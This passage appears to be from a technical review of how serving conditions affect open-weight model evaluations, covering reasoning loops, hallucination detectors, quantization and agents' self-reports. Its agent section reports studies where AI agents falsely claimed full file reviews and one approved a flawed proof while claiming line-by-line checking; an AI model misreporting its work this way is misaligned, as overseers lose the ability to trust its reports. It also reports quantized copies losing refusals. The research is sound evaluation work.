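The thresholds also need recalibrating for reasoning models, because ordinary text introduces new words more slowly as it gets longer. If the number of distinct tokens grows with the square root of the length, a healthy answer's rate of new tokens falls below a tenth of its average over the first 400 tokens at about token 10,000. On that assumption, the rule would start cutting off good reasoning well before a 30,000-token limit.

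Some ways of using the model's confidence to detect loops fail. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a monitor that adds the log-probability of each chosen token to the entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was. The sum is close to zero in a confident loop because both terms are, but it also averages zero in healthy sampling because the terms cancel out. On synthetic data, the monitor flagged 42% of confident loops and 63% of healthy streams.

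None of these methods measures over-reflection, where a model restates earlier steps in different words. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) trained a detector to recognise such steps. It classified 91.5% of test steps correctly and left 93.6% of the new steps unflagged. At that rate, a chain with 27 new steps would get nearly two false flags on average, so a single flagged step is weak evidence that the whole chain is over-reflecting.

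### Recognising a loop and predicting one

A detector that reads finished transcripts can wait for the repetition to appear, but software meant to prevent a loop has to act earlier. A method that works for detection may therefore not work for prevention. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori et al., 2026) presents a test that scores the two separately.

They used three instruction-tuned models with seven or eight billion parameters and sampled ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts, at a temperature of 0.7 and with a limit of 4,096 tokens. A language model judged which answers that hit the limit were loops and marked where each loop began. People then checked these labels in the test sets. The onset is the first token of the first cycle, before anything has repeated.

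They also used a separate validation set to choose the lowest alarm threshold that flagged no more than 5% of healthy answers, and kept that threshold for the test. Without a limit on false alarms, a monitor could count as predicting every loop by flagging every answer.

The usual score for such monitors, AUROC, measures how well they separate looping answers from healthy ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A rule that flagged answers only when they hit the token limit scored about 0.999, even though the loop had used up the token budget by then. Scoring monitors by when they first raise an alarm gives very different results.

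| First alarm before the loop began | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Repeated n-grams | 14% | 30% | 7% |
| Share of repeated tokens in a window | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| Probe on the model's activations | 66% | 59% | 26% |

The percentages count only the loops that set off an alarm. The n-gram rule did worse than random alarms because the first pass through a cycle is new text, with no repeats to count. The probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, gave a warning before most loops in Apertus and Llama, typically 137 to 172 tokens ahead. In Mistral, its median alarm came 108 tokens late. On prompts from sources it wasn't trained on, the Llama probe's early-warning rate fell to 20%.

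Even in the best of these results, an alarm from the probe would be a poor reason to stop an answer. In the main Apertus test, 116 of about 3,650 answers looped. The probe warned before roughly 76 of those loops, but it also raised an alarm on about 200 healthy answers.

Duan and colleagues earlier reported catching 64–76% of statement loops before they began, but with false alarms on 24–34% of normal answers. Half the answers in their test set looped. If only 5% of answers loop, and a monitor catches 75% of those but also flags 30% of normal answers, almost nine in ten of its alarms will be false.

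A researcher who only wants to count loops can avoid all this by letting the answers finish and running a text detector afterwards. This uses more tokens, but it doesn't change the behaviour under study.

### What loops do to a study's results

A looping answer almost always scores as wrong. If a model would solve 80% of a set of math problems but loops on 30% of them regardless of difficulty, its score falls to 56%. A reader could mistake the 24-point drop for a lack of mathematical ability. Dropping the looped answers inflates the score, because hard problems cause more loops, so the remaining set is easier. It is better to report the score with loops counted as failures, the loop rate, and the results of a rerun at the developer's recommended settings.

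Average reasoning length is even more sensitive. If 90% of answers take 6,000 tokens and the other 10% loop until a 30,000-token limit, the mean is 8,400, which is 40% above the length of a normal answer. Doubling the limit would raise it to 11,400 without any change in how the model reasons. The median would stay at 6,000 in both cases. A study that counts words such as "wait" to measure self-correction has the same problem, since one loop can contribute thousands of them. (Quantization can also lengthen reasoning without causing a loop, so a longer average alone doesn't identify the cause.)

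Many of these loops are avoidable. Pipis and colleagues note that most developers recommend a temperature high enough to prevent looping, and cite the pages for R1 and QwQ-32B. Using greedy decoding anyway can also change the size of the effect a study measures.

*EMO*, for example, uses greedy decoding for its main results, mostly with a limit of 8,192 tokens, even for reasoning models. Under these settings, its method raised Qwen3-8B's score on GPQA Diamond by 7.6 points. At a temperature of 0.6 with three times the token limit, the gain was 4.5 points. The corresponding gains were 8.0 and 5.6 points on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but 3.9 and 6.1 on the broader MMLU-Pro test. These are single runs, and the temperature and the limit changed together, so we can't tell how much of any difference between the two settings came from loops.

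A repetition penalty is a riskier remedy than the recommended temperature, as the lower GSM8K score under Ollama's default penalty showed.

The decoding settings also affect whether a loop is evidence of a faulty endpoint. At a temperature of 0.6, none of the 12 open reasoning models that Duan and colleagues tested looped on more than three of the 30 problems in AIME 2025. If an endpoint loops on a third of such problems at the recommended temperature, it is reasonable to suspect a serving fault. Under greedy decoding, a small distilled model may loop that often even when it is served correctly.

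## False statements in long answers and in agents' reports of their own work

Checks on the form of the text can catch a loop or a stray character, but they can't catch a wrong date in a well-written biography or an agent's false claim that it read a file.

### Measuring hallucination in long answers

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so marking the whole answer right or wrong loses most of the information. Tools such as FActScore and SAFE split the answer into single-fact claims, look for evidence on each, and decide whether the evidence supports it. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" contains three claims: her birthplace, her birth year and her prizes. According to Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, one sentence can produce tens of claims, each needing several searches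 and model calls.

Precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports. A model can raise its precision by saying less, so researchers should also report how much it said. One common score, F1@K, does this by setting a target of K supported facts. For an answer with S supported claims, recall is

R<sub>K</sub> = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K combines this recall with precision in the same way as the trigger F1 for Kimi K2's tool calls.

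Suppose a short answer makes 10 claims, 9 of them supported (90% precision), and a long one makes 60 claims, 48 of them supported (80%). With K set at 50, the short answer scores 30% and the long one 87%. With K at 10, the short answer scores one point higher than the long one. Researchers should therefore choose K before they see the results, and publish the claim counts too. The counts also help detect degraded output, because an endpoint that cuts answers short may reduce the number of claims without changing precision.

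The checker makes mistakes too. Obeso and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to check names, dates, citations and similar details, and tested it on Wikipedia passages with errors they had inserted. It caught 80.6% of the 904 errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. At those error rates, if the share of false details in a text doubled from 5% to 10%, the measured share would rise only from 19% to 22%.

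### Current rates for open-weight models

Hallucination rates depend heavily on the task and on how hallucination is defined. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) measured the share of claims that the source documents didn't support, excluding retrieval errors.

| Model | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.54% |
| DeepSeek R1, V3.1 and V3.2 | 3–5% |
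| Mistral 3 | 13.0% |

Mistral 3's rate was 100 times Kimi K2.6's, although its accuracy was only about two percentage points lower (81.3% versus 83.5%). R1 was more accurate than the other two DeepSeek models but hallucinated more.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall without giving models documents to rely on. Cohere's Command A+ had a hallucination rate of 14%, the third-lowest of any model. This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that weren't fully correct, including refusals. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 would have a rate of 25%, even though only 10% of its responses were wrong.

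Neither test measures false claims in long answers written from memory, so neither gives a baseline for them. Moonshot AI and Z.ai have also released models newer than Kimi K2.6 and GLM-4.7.

### Detectors that read activations

Claim-by-claim checking is too slow to run while a model writes. Obeso and colleagues wanted a detector fast enough to do so, and they focused on entities, such as names, dates and citations, because these correspond to specific tokens in the text. They had five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B) write long answers to factual prompts. Claude then labelled each entity as supported or not.

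From these labels they trained probes on each model's internal activations. For token i, a linear probe computes

p<sub>i</sub> = σ(w · h<sub>i</sub> + b)

where h<sub>i</sub> is the model's activations at a layer about 95% of the way through the network, w and b are learned, and σ converts the result into a probability. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. In "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong.

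A second version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. The adapters improve detection but can change what the model writes, so a researcher studying the model's behaviour should run them on a separate copy of the model. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each cell shows the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, and then the share of hallucinations caught at a 10% false-alarm rate.

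| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long factual answers | 0.71, 39% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
| HealthBench, long medical answers | 0.60, 26% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.81, 55% | 0.95, 86% | 0.98, 95% |
| MATH, mathematics problems | 0.79, 40% | 0.86, 69% | 0.88, 65% |

Semantic entropy, the comparison method, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings disagree. The probes clearly outperform it on long answers, but they are unreliable for judging a single statement. The LoRA probe's LongFact result implies that if 10% of entities are false, fewer than half its flags would be correct. The probes can also miss false relationships between real entities, such as a marriage between two people who never met.

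Probes trained on one model worked nearly as well on text from another, typically losing 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC. Researchers who use commercial endpoints can therefore check the returned text by passing it through a model they host themselves. Probes in smaller models did worse on text from larger ones, perhaps because the smaller model lacks the relevant facts.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, reused the prompts and trained Gemma 3 12B to retract or correct claims that a probe had flagged, with other probes supplying the reward. The full system was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original model. Of that reduction, 10 points came from the retrained model writing more accurately on its own, 35 from inserting the corrections into the text while the model was still writing, and 13 from the corrections themselves. Someone who ran only the retrained weights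 would miss most of the benefit. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that its probes detected hallucinations, but that steering the model's activations with the same signal didn't reduce them.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found that four of the six test sets they examined put the correct answer in the prompt. On one of these, a simple text comparison scored 0.98 without reading any activations. On RAGTruth, where models had answered freely from supplied documents, all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

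Hussain and Kantarcioglu didn't test the probes from Obeso and colleagues. The models in Obeso and colleagues' work also answered freely, so the flaw in the prompts doesn't apply to those results. The RAGTruth result is still a warning against using such probes to check what an agent says about files it has read, because Obeso and colleagues trained theirs on facts about the world. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 4-bit copies of the models, and one copy produced invalid numbers on one test until they switched it to 8 bits. But compression is unlikely to explain the RAGTruth scores, since two trained probes reached about 0.91 on another test set of freely written answers.

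Finding where a hallucination begins is harder still. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tried this on three models of up to seven billion parameters, and their best F1 for detecting the first false token was 0.35. They also found that activations from a different model, even a smaller one, could work as well as those from the model that wrote the text.

Some detectors use only the text. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a trained detector with 0.6 billion parameters outperformed the much larger QwQ-32B at finding errors in reasoning. Such detectors also need careful testing. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) replaced the final answer in each response with the correct one and left the reasoning unchanged. Several detectors' results changed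 substantially, so they had relied more on the answer than on the reasoning.

### Agents that claim to have read everything

An agent's logs contain most of the evidence needed to check its report of its own work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five review tasks and planted defects in the files.

| Task | Files | Planted defects |
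|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
| Check a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Plan a software team's next sprint from its backlog | 519 | 3 |

The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review and did not pressure them to hide anything. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three tasks. The eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own command-line agents, and the four open-weight models all ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

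The researchers established a false claim of full coverage as follows:

1. They found the lines in each file that appeared in no other file.
2. They searched everything the tools had returned to the agent, or to any subagents it had delegated work to, for those lines.
3. They counted a file as touched if at least one of its unique lines appeared. A filename in a directory listing wasn't enough.
4. If any file was untouched, a judge compared the agent's final report with the coverage record. It decided whether the report admitted the gap, left it out, or explicitly claimed a full review.

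This method favors the agents, because it counts a file as touched if the agent saw even one line of it. Even so, one Claude Sonnet 5 run claimed to have read all 240 proofs in full after touching one. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was fairly consistent. The researchers had it judge every incomplete run eight times, and it gave the same verdict each time for 91.1% of those runs.

The results for the open-weight models are out of 100 runs each. The last column is the share of incomplete reviews that either did not mention the gap or claimed full coverage.

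| Model | All files touched | Gap admitted | Gap left out | Full review falsely claimed | Misleading, among incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |

Across all 12 models, 67.9% of reviews were incomplete, and 80.4% of those were misleading. The open-weight models were within the range of the proprietary ones. Runs with false claims also missed more of the planted defects, 58.2% compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file.

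The largest task contains about 381,000 tokens, which fits in the proprietary models' context windows, but Smyth and colleagues can't rule out that context limits affected the open-weight models. A file still counts as touched if its text later drops out of the context, though the agent could then lose track of which files it had left to read.

The other complication is that each GLM model delegated work to subagents in 74 of its 100 runs. If a subagent falsely reports that it has read its share of the files, the main agent may repeat the claim with nothing in its own context to contradict it. In a separate experiment with six proprietary models, 80.7% of incomplete reviews were still misleading when the researchers prohibited subagents, so delegation can't be the whole explanation, at least for those models.

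### The same model on two providers

The researchers ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B on two providers each, with ten runs per task on each provider. They kept each run on one provider throughout.

| Model and provider | All files touched | Gap admitted | Gap left out | Full review falsely claimed | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek on Baidu | 14 | 6 | 7 | 23 | 61% |
| DeepSeek on Novita | 19 | 4 | 8 | 19 | 42% |
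| Qwen on Alibaba | 19 | 4 | 2 | 25 | 42% |
| Qwen on Novita | 24 | 6 | 3 | 17 | 38% |

Smyth and colleagues call the differences between providers material but don't test whether they exceed chance. A chi-squared test on the four counts of coverage verdicts gives a p-value of about 0.66 for DeepSeek and 0.44 for Qwen, so identical providers would often produce differences this large.

DeepSeek's 19-point gap in missed defects is less clear. With 15 defects and ten runs per task, each provider had 150 chances to miss one. If the misses were independent, the p-value would be about 0.001. But an agent that stops reading early tends to miss several defects at once. If the defects in a run were always missed or found together, the p-value would be about 0.06. The true value is probably between those two figures, which makes a real difference likely enough to justify a rerun. Qwen's four-point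 gap could easily be due to chance.

The study was too small to show that the providers are equivalent. With 50 runs per provider, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 27 percentage points or more in the rate of false claims. Detecting a 10-point gap would take nearly 400 runs per provider.

Eight of the 200 DeepSeek and Qwen runs initially delivered no review, and most of the eight ended with a message that work was still under way. A careless scorer might have counted those messages as false reports. The researchers read the logs and reran each of the eight on the same provider, and every rerun delivered a review.

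### Tracing a false statement to its source

Suppose an agent reports that all 40 of a program's tests passed, when three failed. The model may have received the results and misreported them, in which case the false statement comes from the weights. The software may have removed the results to make room in the context. The test command may have timed out before returning any results. Or a serving fault may have caused the model to misread them, as when the faulty engine in an earlier case got a sandwich order wrong.

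| Source | What to look for in the log | Rerun that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The failed tests, in full, in the last request | The false report persists when the reference implementation gets the same request |
| Cut-off context | A prompt token count below the harness's own, or a summary in place of the results | It becomes rarer with the missing text restored, or with a task short enough to fit |
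| Missing tool result | A call with no matching result, or an empty result, timeout or error | It becomes rarer with the real result inserted |
| Damaged endpoint | Often nothing; sometimes stray characters or an unexpected change of provider | It becomes rarer when the reference implementation gets the same request |

The log needs to contain the exact request that went to the model. A record of what the tools returned isn't enough, because the harness may have shortened or dropped a result before passing it on. A harness can even skip the call altogether, as one did when a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same reply. Token counts from a provider are useful but not conclusive, since they may cover the text it received and not the text the model read. (Calls to undeclared tools, which Kimi K2 sometimes made, are easier to spot because the log already contains both the call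 and the list of tools.)

It makes sense to restore any missing input first and then compare the endpoint with the reference implementation, using the same sampling settings. Each comparison needs many samples because even a correctly working copy of the model may make the false report. If it does so 40% of the time, a single rerun has a 60% chance of producing an accurate report and wrongly suggesting that the endpoint is faulty.

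Replaying only the last request also leaves earlier damage in the context. If the endpoint garbled a note the agent wrote for itself 20 steps earlier, the reference implementation will receive the same garbled note and may produce the same false report. Rerunning the whole task on the reference implementation avoids this but takes more compute.

A very short task can rule out some causes with less effort. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off on a single defective proof. When it approved the proof, it had restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, and it claimed to have checked the argument line by line. Because the model had only one file to read, a crowded context is very unlikely to explain this.

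A false statement is deceptive only if the model had reason to think it was false, so a study of deception must rule out cut-off context, missing results and damaged endpoints. An agent that never received the failed test results may have invented a result, which is a fault worth measuring, but it wasn't hiding the failures. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming by whether the agent's own context contradicts its report, and make no claim about intent. To call an overclaim deception, a researcher would at least have to show that the contradicting evidence was still in the context when the model wrote its report.

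Setup faults can also create a false difference between experimental conditions. If agents in a "high-pressure" condition get an extra 50,000 tokens of background, more of their runs may exceed an endpoint's context limit. They would then make more false reports even if the pressure had no effect. A simple check is to count failures by condition. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) planned 45,600 answers from 38 models through OpenRouter and left 198 unscored, rather than marking them wrong, because they were cut off or returned an error. The unscored answers were spread evenly across the four conditions, so they couldn't explain the study's main effect, a 12.3-point drop in accuracy when a problem included an irrelevant passage.

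## Quantized copies that keep their scores and change their behaviour

Hosts quantize models deliberately, because a smaller copy needs fewer GPUs, whereas a missing template token or a corrupted cache is unintended. They usually justify quantization by showing that the copy scores about as well as the original on standard benchmarks. But scores can stay about the same even when the model changes in which questions it gets right and how long it reasons about them. In one study of small models, they also stayed about the same when refusals collapsed.

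### Rounding weights and rounding the cache

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, divides each weight w by a scale s and keeps the nearest whole number q. When the engine needs the weight, it multiplies back:

q = round(w / s), ŵ = s × q

Four bits can represent 16 whole numbers, such as −8 to 7. If the largest of four weights is 0.70, dividing it by a scale of 0.10 gives 7. Three bits can represent only −4 to 3, so the scale has to grow to about 0.23 for the largest weight to fit.

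| Original weight | 4-bit number | 4-bit weight | 3-bit number | 3-bit weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 3 | 0.70 |
| −0.33 | −3 | −0.30 | −1 | −0.23 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |

If all four inputs are 1, the original weights add up to 0.53, the 4-bit ones to 0.50 and the 3-bit ones to 0.70. One unusually large weight increases the rounding error for the other weights that share its scale. Adding a weight of 2.80 to this group would raise the 4-bit scale to 0.40 and round the 0.12 to zero. Most methods therefore give each small group of weights, often 128, its own scale.

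Better methods round the weights more carefully. GPTQ works through the model layer by layer and tries to keep each layer's output on some sample text close to the original. AWQ uses sample text to find the weights that matter most and rescales them to reduce their rounding error. NF4 needs no sample text and uses 16 unevenly spaced values that suit the bell-shaped distribution that weights typically have.

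The KV cache holds values that the engine computes during a conversation, so a host can quantize it without changing the checkpoint. Unlike the errors in rounded weights, which are the same for every prompt, the errors in a rounded cache vary between conversations, and the model reads more rounded entries as the context grows. Hosts can also round activations, the values that pass from one layer to the next. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W4A4KV4 means 4-bit weights, activations and cache. A plain "4-bit" label normally refers to the weights alone.

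### Answers that change while the average stays put

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) is the standard account of why equal accuracy doesn't mean equal behaviour. It uses "flips" for answers that change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after compression. In one test, a 4-bit AWQ copy of Llama 2 13B lost only 0.15 percentage points of accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but 6.36% of its answers flipped, in nearly equal numbers each way.

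| | Right at 4 bits | Wrong at 4 bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at 16 bits | 5,029 | 325 | 5,354 |
| Wrong at 16 bits | 310 | 4,336 | 4,646 |
| Total | 5,339 | 4,661 | 10,000 |

The 325 losses and 310 gains nearly cancel, so the score fell by just 15 answers. Another 370 or so answers changed from one wrong option to another, which brings the total number of changed answers to about 1,000.

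Rounding corrects many answers because it mostly changes ones the model was unsure of, and those were more often wrong to begin with. The 4-bit copy changed 6.0% of the right answers and 14.6% of the wrong ones. If the model picked at random among the other three options, about a third of the changed wrong answers would become right. Nearly half did, because the model didn't give those options equal probability.

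Flips matter a lot to a study that compares individual answers, but little to one that reports only an average on a similar task. If the baseline runs at 16 bits and the treated model at 4, about 6% of answers may flip even when the treatment has no effect.

The number of bits is also a poor predictor of the flip rate. With 8-bit GPTQ weights, the same Llama model flipped on 0.43% of questions. Two other 8-bit methods, which also rounded the activations, produced flip rates of 3.35% and 8.65%.

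Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, looked at individual tokens instead of whole answers. She had 802 altered copies of 19 models read the same text as the originals, and counted the positions where the most likely next token differed. That share closely tracked the total variation between the two sets of probabilities:

TV = ½ Σ<sub>x</sub> |p(x) − q(x)|

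Total variation is one minus the overlap between two copies' next-token probabilities, the same overlap that sets the acceptance rate in speculative decoding. The median ratio of changed top choices to total variation was 1.05, so an average total variation of 0.03 means that about three top choices in 100 differ. The relation held for both cache quantization and rounded weights, though the ratio fell below one on code for two models. At three changes in 100, two copies under greedy decoding would typically start writing different text within a few dozen tokens, though they may still reach the same answer.

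### Longer reasoning at similar accuracy

The long outputs of reasoning models leave far more room for such differences. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) compares 16-bit models with 4-bit and 3-bit copies on six benchmarks of mathematics, science, code and general reasoning. The table gives average accuracy and the average change in reasoning length.

| Copy | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Qwen3-4B length | Qwen3-30B accuracy | Qwen3-30B length |
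|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 72.5% | | 74.8% | |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 71.6% | +12.0% | 74.6% | +3.7% |
| 4-bit AWQ | 73.2% | +8.2% | 74.1% | +14.4% |
| 4-bit round-to-nearest | 61.2% | +42.5% | 75.6% | +43.0% |
| 3-bit GPTQ | 67.1% | +48.7% | 74.7% | +19.0% |
| 3-bit AWQ | 45.7% | +276.1% | 68.4% | +32.8% |

Round-to-nearest quantization made the larger model's reasoning 43% longer and raised its accuracy by 0.8 points, though the accuracy gain is probably noise because each benchmark had at most 100 questions. A researcher who used reasoning length to measure effort or difficulty would get a very different result from this copy, and checking its accuracy would not reveal the problem.

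The sample text used in quantization also matters. When Lian and colleagues prepared a 3-bit GPTQ copy of Qwen3-4B with mathematical reasoning instead of Wikipedia text, its accuracy rose from 28% to 65% and its average reasoning length fell from 30,000 tokens to 12,000. The model, method and bit width are therefore not enough to identify a quantized copy.

On a multi-turn tool-use test, 4-bit GPTQ lengthened Qwen3-4B's reasoning by 13% and barely changed its accuracy. The 3-bit copy's accuracy fell from 52% to 31%, but it made almost as many tool calls as the original (7.4 per task compared with 7.6), so a log that only counted calls would not have shown the drop.

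All the benchmark answers in the table came from greedy decoding, so some of the extra length may be loops that the recommended settings would have prevented. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, and found that 4-bit copies with only the weights rounded stayed close to the original in accuracy and length. They tested different models, so the decoding settings may not explain all of the difference between their results and those in the table.

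More aggressive rounding lengthened reasoning even at that temperature. These results are for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek R1, tested on the 500 problems in MATH-500. The last column counts wrong answers where the model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it.

| Copy | Accuracy | Average reasoning | Right answer abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 85.6% | 5,200 tokens | 19 |
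| 3-bit GPTQ | 71.6% | 6,800 tokens | 39 |
| W4A4KV4 | 66.4% | 8,000 tokens | 64 |
| 3-bit AWQ | 47.0% | 23,400 tokens | 139 |

Abandoned answers made up 26% of the original's errors and 52% of the 3-bit AWQ copy's. To find out why, Lotfi and colleagues compared the two models' probabilities at each position. The probabilities differed most where the original's prediction was already uncertain, and there the 3-bit copy too often produced words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively". The probabilities were closest for mathematical symbols and formatting. Lowering the scores of 50 hesitation words shortened the reasoning by 12–23% on average, mostly without loss of accuracy.

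In a study of self-correction or doubt in reasoning models, much of the hesitation in a 3-bit copy may be due to the rounding.

### A change in how small models fail

Models without long reasoning may do the opposite and skip steps. For *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, Oladri, Priya and Wu (2026) collected 30,000 answers from five instruction-tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, at 32 bits, 16 bits and 4 bits (NF4). Accuracy fell by at most 3.1 points. A judge model sorted the wrong answers by type. In Llama 3.2 3B, the share of these that skipped necessary steps or made unjustified leaps rose from 44% at 32 bits to 78% at 4 bits. Oladri and colleagues infer that NF4 weakens the model's ability to sustain a chain of reasoning.

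The step-skipping result is the best supported in the paper, because a second judge agreed with 81% of the step-skipping labels. The other results are poorly supported. Errors that start early and carry through the working appeared almost to vanish at 4 bits, but the second judge agreed with none of the 36 labels of that type it checked. The paper's table of examples also marks two correct answers as wrong, including 150 miles for a car that travels at 60 mph for 2.5 hours.

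The paper also tracks how often models give right answers with missing or unverifiable reasoning. Its conclusion describes an increase under NF4, but its figures show a decrease. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share fell from 29.9% at 32 bits to 13.8% at 16 bits, and was 13.6% at 4 bits. Almost all of that drop was already there at 16 bits, so quantization to 4 bits can't explain it. Something else in the setup may have differed between the 32-bit and 16-bit runs.

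### Refusals that disappear while quality holds

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models of up to about seven billion parameters, in 51 combinations of model and precision. The quality tests measured coherence and similarity to reference answers, and the safety tests included harmful requests that the model should refuse. In nine combinations, quality improved or stayed within two points of the baseline while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. The table shows five of the nine, with quality measured by BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts.

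| Model | 4-bit method | Change in quality | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

A grading error is unlikely to explain losses this large. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 answers from the safety tests, and each of the nine combinations stayed in its original category.

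It is less certain that rounding caused the changes in refusal rates. Copies in Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format for llama.cpp, changed their refusal rates by at most 2.7 points according to the main judge, compared with up to 51 for GPTQ and 57 for AWQ. GPTQ and AWQ may reduce refusals more, but they also usually run on different software from Q4_K_M, and a wrong chat template could stop a model from refusing. The eight-point gain in quality is suspicious too, because rounding rarely improves a model. Running the 16-bit weights with the same engine and template as the GPTQ copy would show whether the rounding or the software setup was responsible.

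Whatever the cause, someone who checked only quality would have approved these copies. A safety study that used one could have reported that Llama 3.2 1B readily complies with harmful requests, even though the 16-bit version refused far more of them.

### Studies that found small effects

Quantizing models to four bits had little effect on how often rewording a medical question changed their answers, according to a May 2026 study. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues reworded 200 medical questions without changing their meaning. They tested eight models of seven or eight billion parameters on two sets of questions, both at 16 bits and in NF4, a 4-bit format. In 15 of the 16 comparisons, the rate of changed answers differed by four percentage points or less between the two formats.

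They also counted the questions where at least one rewording changed whether the model was right. NF4 changed that figure by between −7 and +8 points. With about 100 questions in each comparison, a single change of this size could be luck. But the figure rose in 13 of the 16 comparisons, and the average change across all 16 was +2.8 points, which hints that NF4 makes models slightly less consistent under rewording. The study also doesn't measure flips between the two precisions, and two copies can be equally consistent under rewording but still disagree on many of the questions.

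In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found that other settings can matter more than precision. They scored three models of seven to nine billion parameters on five benchmarks for truthfulness, bias, toxicity and excessive refusal. They kept precision at NF4 and varied the prompt template, the decoding, the number of worked examples and the scoring method. On every benchmark, at least one pair of models changed places in the ranking. On XSTest, which tests for excessive refusal, changing the settings could produce any of the six possible rankings.

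They deliberately tested only three models, with one fixed sample of questions per benchmark, and claim nothing about evaluations in general. They also ran a smaller set of configurations at 16 bits. The ranking matched the NF4 ranking in 17 of 18 cases, and the median score difference was 1.7 points, although one score moved by 20.7. For comparing these three models, an unreported template would have been a bigger problem than an unreported switch to NF4.

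### Why the results differ

How much the model has to write explains much of the disagreement. Alkaeed and colleagues read each answer from the probabilities of a single token, A to E, so a small error had no later steps to affect. Dutta and colleagues tested one 4-bit copy of Llama 2 70B on both short and long answers. Its answers flipped on 5.7% of MMLU questions, which only required picking a letter, and on 18.3% of GSM8K problems, which required writing out several steps. Its GSM8K accuracy rose by 0.9 points despite those flips.

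Quantization also changes more answers on hard questions, because the model is less sure of them. The same Llama copy flipped on only 3.8% of questions in PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical reasoning. In Lian and colleagues' tests, 4-bit round-to-nearest cut Qwen3-4B's score on AIME competition problems from 77% to 50% but didn't lower its PIQA score.

Bit width matters most at the low end. Four-bit weights from a careful method usually preserve accuracy and roughly preserve reasoning length, more reliably in larger models. Three-bit weights and W4A4KV4 often don't. Larger models tend to lose less accuracy even at three bits. With 3-bit AWQ, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 lost 4 points of accuracy on average, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version lost 39 on MATH-500. The refusal results don't fit this pattern well because the largest losses came at four bits.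 This is another reason to check the software behind those results.

A long agent task on a small 3-bit model therefore combines most of the known risks. A multiple-choice test on a large 4-bit model has few of them, as long as only the average score matters.

### When low precision is the original

A copy with fewer bits can stay close to the developer's version. In quantization-aware training, the model trains with simulated rounding, so its weights adapt to the rounding errors. Lian and colleagues used one such method to make a 3-bit copy of Qwen3-4B that scored 68% with an average of 9,500 reasoning tokens. The 16-bit original scored 73% with 8,500 tokens, and their best 3-bit GPTQ copy scored 65% with about 12,000.

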